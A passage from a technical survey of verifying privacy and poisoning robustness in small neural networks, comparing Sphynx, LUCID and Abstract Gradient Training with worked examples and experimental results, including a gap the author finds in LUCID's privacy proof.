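The envelope is tighter here, but it adds a variable and four constraints for every product, and its tightness depends on the ranges supplied for w and x. For a single neuron with non-negative inputs, it has no advantage over the two inequalities. It is mainly useful in problems where the same weight appears many times, such as an encoding of the training run, because it keeps w as a variable and so requires the weight to have the same value everywhere it appears.

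### Two networks with one input

An interval network is enough to prove LDCP. The full network and all the leave-one-out networks lie inside it, so if it can only produce label A in a neighbourhood, they all produce label A there.

LUCID, the label service described earlier, needs a claim about every possible input. It looks for the largest margin that the full network gives to any leaking input, and can then treat every input with a margin above that threshold as safe without a separate proof. Finding the threshold means finding where two networks disagree, so the verification problem has to include both.

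The encoding comes from work on global robustness, which covers all inputs instead of one neighbourhood. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) asked how large a network's margin must be to ensure that a given perturbation, such as a change in brightness, cannot change any input's label. Because a solver cannot take "for every input" as a constraint, their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the worst counterexample, the input with the largest margin whose perturbed version gets a different label. Its MILP contains the network twice, once for the original input and once for the perturbed one.

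For privacy, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen keep the input the same and change the network. In LUCID the first copy is the full network N and the second is an interval network N′ covering the leave-one-out networks. For each label, the solver maximises β subject to

margin of N at x ≥ β, margin of N′ at x ≤ 0, and every coordinate of x between 0 and 1.

Both margins are for the label in question, so the second constraint says that some network in N′ no longer clearly prefers it.

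The second copy makes verification much harder. If each copy has 100 unstable neurons, the worst case rises from 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to 2²⁰⁰. However, the two copies behave almost identically, and the solver can use this similarity if the encoding includes bounds on how much they differ.

The neuron above shows how much these difference bounds help. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1. In the full network z lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and in the interval network its counterpart z′ lies between −0.7 and 2.7. Judging by these ranges alone, the two could differ by as much as 3.2. Subtracting the formulas first gives

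z′ − z = (w₁′ − 2)x₁ + (w₂′ + 1)x₂ + (b′ − 0.5).

Each bracket lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the difference is at most 0.3. A ReLU cannot increase the gap between two numbers, so the outputs y and y′ also differ by at most 0.3. LUCID adds this to the MILP as y − 0.3 ≤ y′ ≤ y + 0.3.

In the next layer, the difference has three sources:

Δz = Δb + Σ (w·Δy + Δw·y′).

The bias may differ, the weight may differ, and the old weight w multiplies any difference from the previous layer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has y as its only input, with weight 1.5 in the full network, and that this weight varies by up to 0.05 while the bias stays fixed. Since y and y′ differ by at most 0.3 and y′ is at most 2.7, the difference can reach 1.5 · 0.3 + 0.05 · 2.7, or about 0.59. Difference bounds therefore tend to weaken with depth.

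Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested their effect on a classifier of Twitter spam accounts with two layers of 50 neurons. Without difference bounds, the solver hit its eight-hour limit for one label with a threshold of 1.62. With them it reached 1.22 in about 11 minutes. (A lower threshold is better, because fewer answers then need noise.)

LUCID also uses the bounds to simplify the MILP. If the difference range of a neuron is at most 0.01 wide, it drops the yes/no variable for that neuron's second copy and encloses the ReLU in a triangle of linear constraints. The first copy stays exact and keeps the second close to it, so the relaxation loses little precision.

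VHAGaR can sometimes use the same yes/no variable for a neuron in both copies of the network. For example, if a perturbation blackens one pixel, any first-layer neuron that does not receive that pixel has exactly the same value in both copies. But removing a training record can shift every weight in the network, which leaves few exact equalities to exploit.

VHAGaR also runs an adversarial attack before the solver, to find inputs with large margins whose classification the perturbation still changes. These inputs give the solver a good lower bound from the start. Together with the constraints between the copies, the attack made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster. A privacy verifier could similarly search for leaking inputs by trial and error, since any it finds gives a lower bound on β.

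### Splitting the set of networks

Branch and bound for robustness usually splits a problem by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. LUCID splits the set of networks instead. A single interval network covering every leave-one-out network gives a safe but loose threshold, because it also contains networks that mix weights from different leave-one-out networks. LUCID therefore groups networks with similar weights, builds a narrower interval network for each group and solves the problem again.

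Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with four leave-one-out networks. One interval network for all four gives a threshold of 0.55. After the split, a group of three gives 0.21 and the fourth network alone gives 0.52. The second figure is exact because it comes from a single network. None of the other three can exceed 0.21, so the overall threshold is 0.52 and LUCID does not need to analyze them separately.

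For the Twitter classifier, splitting cut the threshold from 1.22 to 0.46. The search can also stop early and still return a safe threshold.

### Which kind of verifier to use

| Method | What it can certify for privacy | Tightness with interval weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Label stability, by bounding the weights during training and then the scores; differences between two networks | Loosest of the propagation methods | About four times an ordinary forward and backward pass |
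| Linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | Label stability | Usually tighter, but too loose for Sphynx | About four times ordinary CROWN |
| MILP with branch and bound | LDCP, and margin thresholds for iDP | Exact for a fully connected interval network with non-negative inputs | Exponential in the number of unstable neurons; a second copy can double the exponent |
| Lipschitz bounds | Label stability, if the distance between the networks is known | Often very loose in deep networks | Roughly one matrix norm per layer |

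The evidence favours MILP for LDCP. Reshef and colleagues also tried interval analysis and DeepPoly, a linear bound method similar to CROWN, in the hope of a faster verifier. They report that both proved too little because their own looseness added to that of the interval network. They give no figures, and neither method uses branch and bound, which makes the strongest linear bound tools precise. Their result is a reason not to rely on plain propagation, but it does not rule out a tool like α,β-CROWN with interval weights.

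Sosnin and colleagues mostly rely on interval propagation because they bound the weights throughout training. They also extended CROWN to interval weights as a tighter option for the forward pass. On a toy problem with ten parameters and 14 training steps, interval propagation gave final weight ranges with a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds, a linear relaxation gave 207.7 in about two and a half minutes, and an exact encoding gave 15.3 in 54 minutes. The exact ranges were 22 times narrower than those from interval propagation, but few real training runs are small enough for the exact encoding.

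A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, a network with margin m is robust at any radius r below m/L, measured in the same distance. Certifying privacy requires the corresponding bound for changes to the weights. If every allowed network lies within distance ρ of the trained one, and the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, then all allowed networks give the same label whenever the trained network's margin is above Kρ.

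For the neuron above, the two weights together can move by at most 0.1·√2, and the input has length at most √2. Their product is 0.2, and the bias adds 0.1. The total is 0.3, the same as the difference bound. In a deep network, the usual method multiplies the largest stretch of every layer, as though one signal could hit the worst direction in all of them, and the result can be far too large. The method also needs ρ from somewhere else, and finding ρ is most of the work. (Developers can also build Lipschitz limits into a network before training it privately, since this caps the length of each gradient.)

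### What makes these proofs hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, but a counterexample to robustness is easy to check by running the network on it. A violation of differential privacy is harder to confirm. Even given the two neighbouring datasets, a checker has to compute the probability of an output under each, which means adding up the probabilities of all the random choices that lead to it.

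*The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2020) studies programs that toss coins but contain no loops. It proves that deciding whether such a program is ε-differentially private is coNP^#P-complete. Roughly, the problem would still require a search over all pairs of neighbouring inputs even if counting the coin-toss outcomes that lead to each output took no time. Approximating a program's ε is also NP-hard. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2022) shows that the decision problem becomes PSPACE-complete once loops are allowed, making it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

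These results make an efficient checker for arbitrary programs very unlikely, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. DP-SGD has a mathematical proof of privacy, so an auditor only has to establish that the code follows the algorithm and that the accountant used the right settings.

LDCP and iDP for labels avoid the probabilities, but they multiply the work by the number of records. Putting every leave-one-out network into one exact MILP would make the exponent grow with the dataset. Solving a separate two-network problem for each record keeps the exponent down but leaves thousands of problems to solve. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried this with 32 parallel workers and got through fewer than 5% of the networks in eight hours. An interval network reduces this to one problem but introduces looseness, which LUCID then has to remove by splitting.

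Label stability certificates based on the whole training run grow with the number of training steps. In Sosnin and colleagues' exact encoding, each neuron needs a new yes/no variable every time training uses an example. Two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 32,561 records, need about 163 million variables. LUCID's two-copy problem needs about 200 for hidden layers of the same size. McCormick envelopes would remove the quadratic constraints from the training problem but make it much larger, because they add a separate product for each weight and each example in a batch.

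### How far privacy verification lags in size

Sphynx's largest networks have 200 hidden neurons, arranged as two layers of 100 or four of 50. LUCID handles similar networks and a small one with two convolutional layers. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 12,000 weights and biases. The largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million, over 10,000 times as many.

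That comparison is somewhat unfair to the privacy verifiers. Reshef and colleagues point out that Sphynx reasons about the parameters of every leave-one-out network. For a dataset of 32,561 records and 12,000 parameters per network, that is roughly 400 million parameters, although this total overstates the difficulty because the networks are so alike. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen add that robustness verifiers usually work on images, which have many more inputs than their own tables of personal data. They also note that other researchers who work on such tables verify networks similar in size to theirs.

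Even so, the gap is large. VHAGaR found the exact threshold for an image classifier with 540 neurons in 72 seconds, but the two copies of the network it compared had the same fixed weights. None of the networks in the Sphynx or LUCID experiments classifies images.

A developer with a larger network can reduce the number of unknown weights by training most of it on public data. Sosnin and colleagues did this in experiments on corrupted training data, using a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. They trained the whole network first, then froze its convolutional layers and bounded only the changes to the dense layers during fine-tuning. For privacy, the weights of layers trained without the private records can stay fixed, so the verifier needs ranges only for the other weights. The certificate then covers only the people whose records were used in fine-tuning.

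## Comparing the network with those trained without one record

Two published systems compare a network with its leave-one-out networks. Sphynx, from Reshef and colleagues, checks LDCP in one neighbourhood at a time and trains only a sample of the leave-one-out networks. LUCID, from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, trains all of them and computes a margin above which no input's label can change.

Both replace an exhaustive check that is simple but slow. Adult Census, the largest dataset in the Sphynx experiments, has 32,561 records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, training all the networks took 47 hours on one graphics processor, and verifying one neighbourhood on all of them took another 5.2 hours. Training happens only once, but verification must be repeated for each neighbourhood, so verifying 100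 neighbourhoods would take about three weeks.

### How Sphynx predicts the weights

Sphynx works as follows:

1. Train the full network.
2. Draw 400 records at random. For each one, train a network without it, using the same architecture, initial weights and random seed.
3. For every weight and bias, predict an interval from the values it has taken so far.
4. Compare each interval with the one from the previous round, dividing the length of their overlap by the length they cover together. If this ratio is at least 0.9 for at least 90% of the intervals, go on to step 5. Otherwise return to step 2 and train 400 more.
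5. Combine the intervals into one interval network and check it at the chosen neighbourhood with the MILP encoding described earlier.

If the interval network can only give one label there, Sphynx certifies the neighbourhood. Otherwise it answers "not LDCP", which really means "unknown".

Using the same seed isolates the effect of the missing record only if the other records also stay in the same order. Shuffling 32,560 records can produce a very different order from shuffling 32,561 with the same seed. The networks then differ for reasons that have little to do with the missing record, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

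Step 3 is the difficult one because the obvious interval, from the lowest observed value to the highest, leaves out too many unseen networks. For the Adult classifier above, intervals built this way from about 2,000 networks contained only 55% of all the networks. A network lies inside only if all of its roughly 12,000 weights and biases fall within their intervals.

Reshef and colleagues instead estimate how the values are distributed and extend the interval into the tails. They subtract the median, divide by the average distance from it, and apply a power transformation that makes a lopsided distribution more regular. They place a small two-sided exponential curve on each value, average the curves to get a smooth density, and choose an interval that leaves a tiny probability α′ outside. They then reverse the transformation and rescale to get an interval for the weight itself. They set α′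 to 0.1 divided by the number of parameters, about 1 in 120,000 here, to limit the chance of missing an unseen network to 10%.

Suppose a weight took the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 in four networks, and the power transformation leaves them unchanged. The median is 1.0 and the average distance from it is 0.05, so the rescaled values are −2, 0, 0 and 2. In these units, the upper end of the interval is

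ln((e⁻² + 1 + 1 + e²)/4) + ln(120,000) ≈ 0.9 + 11.7 = 12.6.

Converting back gives 1.0 + 12.6 · 0.05 = 1.63, and by symmetry the lower end is 0.37. The interval is over six times as wide as the observed range, mostly because α′ is so small. A sample of 2,000 values already reaches much further into the tails. On the Adult classifier, Sphynx's intervals were on average 2.8 times as wide as the exact ones.

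### What Sphynx proved, and how often it was wrong

Reshef and colleagues used two other datasets besides Adult. Bank Marketing records whether clients of a Portuguese bank subscribed to a product, and Default of Credit Card Clients records missed payments in Taiwan. For each dataset they trained networks with two layers of 50 neurons, two of 100 and four of 50, all about 80% accurate. They checked 100 inputs for each of three kinds of neighbourhood:

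- the input alone (r = 0)
- every input within r = 0.05
- every value of one sensitive feature, which was sex for Adult and Credit, and age for Bank.

Sphynx's results matched exhaustive checking in 93.3% of cases. In 5.5% the neighbourhood was LDCP but Sphynx could not prove it, and in 1.1% Sphynx issued a false certificate. The worst combination of network and neighbourhood had 9% false certificates. These are shares of all the checks, so false certificates must make up a larger share of the certificates Sphynx issued.

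All the networks did very well at r = 0. At r = 0.05 the results varied by network. Two of the Bank classifiers were fairly robust, but the four-layer one was not. A failure at r = 0.05 may have nothing to do with privacy, because LDCP includes ordinary local robustness. Running a standard verifier on the full network first shows whether that network already fails local robustness on its own.

Sphynx trained about 7% of the networks on average, with a range from 4.5% to 13%. The times for the classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons were:

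| Dataset | Records | Networks Sphynx trained | Training, all networks | Training, Sphynx | One neighbourhood, all networks | One neighbourhood, Sphynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 2,024 | 46.6 hours | 2.9 hours | 5.2 hours | 0.72 seconds |
| Bank | 31,648 | 2,536 | 41.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 5.6 hours | 0.69 seconds |
| Credit | 21,000 | 2,234 | 19.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 3.6 hours | 0.64 seconds |

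Across all nine networks, training was 13.6 times faster and verification about 17,000 times faster. Only the training speedup comes from sampling. Verification is faster because Sphynx checks one interval network instead of thousands of ordinary ones. A developer can get that speedup without sampling by training every leave-one-out network, taking the exact lowest and highest value of each weight, and verifying the resulting interval network. On the Adult classifier, this would take 47 hours of training instead of 3, but a certificate would then cover every record. The exact intervals are also narrower on average, so the verifier should prove more.

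### The people a Sphynx certificate leaves out

Reshef and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the interval network contains a randomly chosen unseen leave-one-out network with probability 0.9. About a tenth of the unseen networks can therefore fall outside it, and the MILP check does not cover those. On the Adult classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, the intervals contained 92.8% of the 32,562 networks and left out about 2,300.

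A network outside the intervals may still give the same label as the others, which is why false certificates were much rarer than missed networks. But the missed networks are the ones with unusual weights, and a person whose removal moves the weights unusually far is a likely candidate for a privacy leak. The error rate for outliers could therefore be much higher than the 1.1% average. The experiments don't break the errors down by person.

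The probability of 0.9 also rests on assumptions that may not hold exactly. Reshef and colleagues assume that the observed values are independent, that there are enough of them to reveal the true distribution, and that the transformed values follow the kind of density fitted to them. They argue that the stopping rule ensures a large enough sample when its thresholds are strict, but in the experiments the rule still allowed a tenth of the intervals to keep changing. The measured coverage was at least 90.1% for all nine networks, so the method worked as intended on these datasets, but this does not prove that it will work for other networks.

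An auditor can test the coverage without any of these assumptions by training more leave-one-out networks for randomly chosen records. If 300 new networks all lie inside the intervals, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all leave-one-out networks lie outside. At Sphynx's actual coverage on the Adult classifier, about 22 of the 300 would lie outside. If a single patient asks whether the certificate covers them, the auditor can check more easily by training the network without that patient's record, since training one such network took about five seconds.

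### LUCID's threshold

LUCID trains every leave-one-out network, so its result does not depend on sampling. Its threshold for each label is the largest margin of any leaking input with that label.

The thresholds are easy to work out by hand for the lender's network from earlier, which outputs "high" for incomes above the average m. The full network has m = 50, and the leave-one-out networks have m = 65, 60 and 25. Incomes above 50 and up to 65 leak because they are "high" for the full network but "low" for at least one of the others. The largest margin is 65 − 50 = 15, so the threshold for "high" is 15. For "low", the incomes that leak run from 25 to 50, so the threshold is 50 − 25 = 25.

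Together they give the noisy range from 25 to 65 described earlier. Computing one threshold per label avoids some unnecessary noise, because a single threshold of 25 would also affect incomes from 65 to 75.

With one input feature, the thresholds pick out exactly the incomes that leak. With more features, they usually include safe inputs too, since an input can have a small margin even where all the networks agree.

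In the earlier four-network example, splitting the interval network lowered the threshold from 0.55 to 0.52. One of the biases is 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in the four networks. The split put the three networks where this bias is at most 0.1 in one group, which gave a result of 0.21, and left the network with 0.3 on its own, which gave 0.52.

LUCID always splits the group with the highest result, because lower results cannot affect the answer until the highest one falls. Here the highest result comes from a single network, so LUCID stops after solving three problems instead of the four needed to check each network separately. It avoids more solves as the dataset grows, because one solve can rule out thousands of similar networks.

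### LUCID's accuracy and cost

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on 11 networks and four datasets. The datasets were Adult and Credit again, one of Twitter spam accounts, and the smallest, Cryptojacking, which contained websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. At ε = 0, the exponential mechanism ignores the network, so every noisy answer is either of the two labels with equal probability. Accuracy still fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 1.1 at ε = 1.

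The table shows one network from each dataset. The exhaustive method runs each input through all the stored networks and adds noise only if they disagree.

| Network | Accuracy without protection | LUCID, ε = 0 | Exhaustive method, ε = 0 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | ALIBI, ε = 1 | Hours to compute LUCID's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking, 4 layers of 30 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 49.3% | 95.6% | 0.2 |
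| Twitter, 2 layers of 50 | 89.7% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 51.5% | 87.6% | 5.3 |
| Adult, 2 layers of 100 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 81.9% | 8.4 |
| Credit, 2 layers of 50 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 12.3 |

The loss in accuracy understates how many answers are random, because a coin toss is right half the time. On the Cryptojacking network in the table, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, so at least a tenth of the test inputs were answered by coin toss. On a small convolutional network for Adult, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.1%. Coin tosses can improve accuracy only on inputs that the network gets wrong more than half the time, so this network's answers near the boundary were probably worse than guessing.

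The exhaustive method lost 0.12 points on average, so most of LUCID's loss comes from using a threshold instead of the exact set of leaking inputs. But the exhaustive method took 25 seconds per answer, versus about 0.16 milliseconds for LUCID, and has to keep every network in memory, which rules it out for most live services. An auditor with a fixed list of 100 inputs to check at r = 0 could use it to check them all in about 42 minutes, without a verifier.

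Computing the thresholds for both labels took 4.8 hours per network on average. This probably excludes the time spent training the leave-one-out networks. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trained for 50 epochs, five times as many as in the Sphynx experiments. At the training speed measured in those experiments, training all the networks for Adult would take over 200 hours on one graphics processor.

Most of the accuracy depends on splitting. In tests of each component on two networks, the average accuracy loss at ε = 0 was 4.4 points with only a single interval network. Bounding the differences between the two copies reduced the loss to 3.0 points, and adding splitting eliminated it. Replacing near-identical neurons with linear constraints mainly saves time. For one label of the Twitter classifier, it raised the threshold from 0.46 to 0.51 but cut computation from 4.6 hours to 1.2, while accuracy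 stayed at 89.3%.

The averages make the comparison with private training look more one-sided than it is. At ε = 1, DP-SGD lost 14.3 points, but ALIBI, another private training method, lost only 2.7. ALIBI was slightly more accurate than LUCID on two of the networks, even when LUCID also used ε = 1. At ε = 0.02, the lowest value the two private training methods could reach, DP-SGD lost 42.3 points and ALIBI lost 28.6.

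DP-SGD also gives a much stronger guarantee than LUCID, as explained earlier. ALIBI's guarantee is harder to classify. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen say it provides differential privacy for the classifier's output, but the paper they cite for it is about label differential privacy, which protects only the label in each training record. Label differential privacy would hide whether a client missed a payment, for example, but not whether that client was in the dataset.

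The DP-SGD networks also look poorly trained. Raising ε from 0.2 to 1 should allow much less noise, yet their average accuracy did not improve. On Adult they scored 76.3% or 76.4% at both settings, and one run at ε = 0.02 scored 23.6%. Since 76.4 and 23.6 sum to 100, these networks probably gave everyone the same label. LUCID beat these runs, but the results are weak evidence of how it would compare with well-tuned DP-SGD.

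One practical advantage of LUCID over both in a live service is that a developer can change ε without retraining, because the thresholds don't depend on ε.

### A gap in LUCID's privacy proof

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that every answer from LUCID satisfies ε-iDP, splitting the proof into two cases. Above the threshold, the full dataset D and all its neighbours lead to the same label, so the service can return it without noise. Below the threshold, the exponential mechanism's probability of returning each label differs by a factor of at most e^ε between D and a neighbour D′.

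Their calculation for the second case assumes that the service adds noise with both datasets. But LUCID computes its thresholds from the training data, so if it ran on D′, it would get different thresholds and might answer the same query without noise.

This happens with the lender's network at an income of 40. If the person who earns 100 does not take part, only the incomes 20 and 30 remain. The full network then has m = 25, its two leave-one-out networks have m = 30 and m = 20, and both thresholds are 5.

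| | All three incomes | Without the income of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of m | 50 | 25 |
| Incomes that get noisy answers | 25 to 65 | 20 to 30 |
| Answer at 40, with ε = 0 | "low" or "high", 50% each | always "high" |

If the service answers "low" at 40, an attacker who knows the other two incomes has proof that the third person took part. iDP requires the probability of "low" with all three incomes (0.5) to be at most e^ε times its probability without the third (0). No finite ε satisfies this, although LUCID was supposed to achieve ε = 0.

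LUCID stores each noisy answer, so repeating the query at 40 reveals nothing more. The attacker can still ask about ten different incomes between 31 and 64. If the third person took part, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one answer will be "low".

The proof does work for a narrower claim. Suppose the service adds noise to incomes from 25 to 65 regardless of which neighbouring dataset it has. Then, for both datasets, the answer at 40 is random and the answer at 70 is "high". Soria-Comas and colleagues' definition of iDP permits this reading because it lets the data holder choose the mechanism for the dataset at hand. But the noisy range itself remains unprotected. Protivash and colleagues' attack exploits the same weakness by searching for where the noise begins.

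With 30,000 records, leaving out one person would usually change the thresholds far less than in this example. Fewer inputs would expose the gap, and an attacker would need to know almost the whole dataset to find them. But the guarantee is supposed to hold against such an attacker. Smooth sensitivity can close the gap.

### From a robustness check to LDCP

The gap concerns the noise that the service adds, and the threshold still holds for the networks themselves. This property of the networks links LUCID to ordinary robustness verification. The link follows from the definitions, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen did not test it in an experiment.

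Let β be any non-negative number at least as large as LUCID's threshold for label c. If the full network's margin for c is above β at some input, the full network and every leave-one-out network label that input c. If a robustness verifier proves that the margin stays above β throughout a neighbourhood, then all these networks give label c to every input in the neighbourhood, which is the definition of LDCP.

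For the lender's network at an income of 90 with r = 20, the lowest margin is 70 − 50 = 20, at an income of 70. This is above the threshold of 15 for "high", so the neighbourhood is LDCP, as the direct comparison of the four networks also showed. With r = 25, the lowest margin is 15, which is not above the threshold. LDCP does fail there, because the network trained on 30 and 100 classifies an income of 65 as "low".

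Many verifiers only report whether the label can change, not the margin. A developer can still use them by subtracting β from the bias of label c in the output layer. The modified network outputs c only where the original margin is above β, so proving that it is robust also proves LDCP.

The small network from the beginning has a margin of 2.5 at the input (0, 0). Suppose its threshold for label A is 0.5, over a range of inputs that includes all the neighbourhoods in question. The verifier now has to prove a margin above 0.5 instead of 0, which reduces the radius that each method can certify:

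| Verifier | Lowest margin it can guarantee | Robust for r below | LDCP for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2.5 − 4r | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 2.5 − 3r | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| MILP or branch and bound | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 | 1 |

At r = 0.9, the exact verifier proves both robustness and LDCP, while CROWN proves neither. At r = 1.1, the exact verifier proves robustness, but LDCP remains unknown. A margin below the threshold does not show that privacy fails, because the threshold comes from the worst leaking input anywhere, and there may be none near this input.

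LUCID's published thresholds suggest the margins real networks would need. For the Adult classifier with two layers of 50 neurons, they were 0.55 and 0.63. If a verifier guaranteed a margin of at least 0.7 within r = 0.05, the neighbourhood would be LDCP for either label. With a guaranteed margin of 0.4, it would only be robust.

For the argument to apply, both steps must use the same trained network and measure the margin in raw scores, because a margin between probabilities is on a different scale. The certificate covers only the part of a neighbourhood within the range LUCID searched, which is 0 to 1 for every feature. A threshold from a search that ran out of time is safe to use, but it will certify fewer neighbourhoods.

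LUCID's main advantage is speed when there are many inputs to check. It runs once per label, and each new neighbourhood then needs only an ordinary robustness check on one network, for which a developer can use the fastest tools available. Some robustness verifiers can also share work between neighbourhoods. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verify several together when the network's computations on them are similar. A developer with only a few neighbourhoods to check may do better with exact weight intervals and Sphynx's verifier, which checks for disagreement only inside the neighbourhood and does not need LUCID's long search.

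Neither system seems to have a direct successor. As of mid-2026, the research group's list, Technion's *Publications*, contained no later verifier for the privacy of training data. The closest recent work, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), studies whether any prompt in a given set can make a model disclose something with more than a certain probability. It examines one trained model and does not compare it with a model trained without a particular record.

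## Bounding every network that training could produce

Retraining without each record, as Sphynx and LUCID do, becomes impractical when two records can be removed, because a dataset of 32,561 records has about 530 million pairs to try. It also cannot cover replacing a record, because the replacement could be anything.

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), from Sosnin and colleagues, handles both cases without training extra networks. During one training run, it keeps lower and upper bounds on the value each weight could have reached if up to k records had been different. The final bounds contain every network the run could have produced.

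### One training step with unknown weights

These certificates assume a fixed data order, initial weights and training settings. A replacement record therefore takes the original's place in its batch, and removing a record leaves its batch one short. If a developer reshuffles the data before retraining, nearly every record moves to a different batch and the bounds no longer apply. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT can work without these assumptions, but that it then needs more computation and gives looser bounds.

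Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run every example in the batch through the network, with a range for each weight, to get a range for each score.
2. Work backwards from the scores to get a range for each example's gradient. If a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, its slope could be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Find the highest and lowest average gradient that any choice of k changed records could produce.
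4. Update the range of each weight.

Step 3 depends on what can happen to the records. If k records can disappear from a batch of b, the highest average comes from dropping the k smallest gradients and averaging the rest. If k records can be replaced, their new gradients need a limit, so training has to clip every coordinate of every gradient to between −κ and κ. (DP-SGD clips the gradient's overall length instead.) The highest possible average is then

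Δ_max = (1/b) · (sum of the b − k largest upper bounds + kκ),

and the lowest, Δ_min, is the mirror image. With learning rate α, a weight between l and u moves to the range from l − αΔ_max to u − αΔ_min.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example now finds the average income m by gradient descent, starting from m = 40 with α = 0.5 and using all three incomes in every batch. The loss for each income is ½(m − income)², so its gradient is m − income.

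| Income | Gradient at step 1 | Gradient at step 2, if one record may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 to 32.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.5 to 22.5 |
| 100 | −60 | −67.5 to −47.5 |

With all three records, the average gradient at step 1 is −10, so m rises to 45. Dropping the gradient of −60 leaves an average of 15 and lowers m to 32.5. Dropping the gradient of 20 leaves an average of −25 and raises m to 52.5. AGT's range after one step is therefore 32.5 to 52.5, which is exact.

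At step 2, m could be anywhere in that range, so each gradient is also a range. The highest average gradient is (32.5 + 22.5)/2 = 27.5 and the lowest is (2.5 − 67.5)/2 = −32.5. The new range for m is 18.75 to 68.75. Training the leave-one-out networks for two steps shows that the actual range is 28.75 to 58.75.

If one record could be replaced instead, with κ = 60, the range after the first step would be 25 to 58.3. The lower end would require a gradient of 60, which means an income of −20. AGT includes this impossible income because it uses only the clipping limit to bound the new record's gradient.

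To certify a prediction, AGT runs the input through the network with the final ranges and checks that the same label always scores highest. After two steps, it can certify that any income above 68.75 gets the label "high" whichever single record is missing. It cannot certify an income of 62, although all four networks give it the same label.

### Why the ranges keep widening

The gap in the lender's example grows quickly:

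| Steps | AGT's range for m | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 to 52.5 | 32.5 to 52.5 |
| 2 | 18.8 to 68.8 | 28.8 to 58.8 |
| 3 | −3.1 to 91.9 | 26.9 to 61.9 |
| 10 | 2,267 wide | 25.0 to 65.0 |

In real training, each step moves a network's m halfway to the average of that network's data, so every version of the network converges. AGT loses this effect because it treats the current m and its gradient as independent. It combines the highest m with the gradient for the lowest m, so each step makes the existing range 1.5 times as wide instead of halving it. AGT also allows a different record to be missing at each step.

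Clipping keeps every gradient between −κ and κ, so one step can widen a weight's range by at most 2ακ. The width therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

Depth makes the bounds even looser because ranges multiply across layers. The gradient of an early weight depends on the weights of all later layers and on which of their ReLUs are active, and AGT has only a range for each. Cross-entropy loss with many classes loosens the bounds further, which is why Sosnin and colleagues get better results on regression and two-class problems.

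The effect of k depends mainly on the batch size. Replacing k records shifts the average gradient by at most 2kκ/b. With k = 50 and b = 20,000, that is 0.5% of κ, but with b = 500 it is 20%. AGT chooses the k worst records separately for each weight, although a real change to the dataset would affect the same k records for every weight.

The earlier ten-parameter toy problem shows how much of this looseness is avoidable. Sosnin and colleagues trained the classifier on 128 points from two interlocking half-moons and let one training label flip. They compared intervals with an exact program that covered either the whole run or a few steps at a time. When it covered a few steps at a time, the program passed only a range for each weight from one group of steps to the next.

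| Method | Total width of the final ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, 1 step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact, 5 steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, 7 steps at a time | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| Exact, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Treating each step exactly removes less than half of the excess width. The rest arises because the method doesn't keep track, from one step to the next, of which weight values can occur together. Solving all the steps together was much faster than solving five or seven at a time, probably because each later group starts from a range of weights instead of a known point. The seven-step version gave looser bounds than the five-step one, perhaps because more of its problems hit the one-hour time limit.

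Retraining the classifier with each of the 128 labels flipped confirmed that the exact ranges were as narrow as possible. Retraining is the simpler method for a problem this small, but AGT becomes useful when there are too many possible datasets to try.

### Poisoned records and deletion requests

An attacker poisons a network by corrupting its training data to damage the network. AGT treats poisoning as another change to the dataset, and most of the large experiments study it. An attacker may be able to alter records only slightly, so Sosnin and colleagues also bound the effect of changing up to k records, each by at most r.

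AGT gave useful bounds on the error of a network trained on about two million electricity readings, even when every record could change a little. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AGT took a few seconds, while deep partition aggregation, which splits the data among many networks and takes a vote, took about 20 hours for 3,000 networks. However, deep partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every test.

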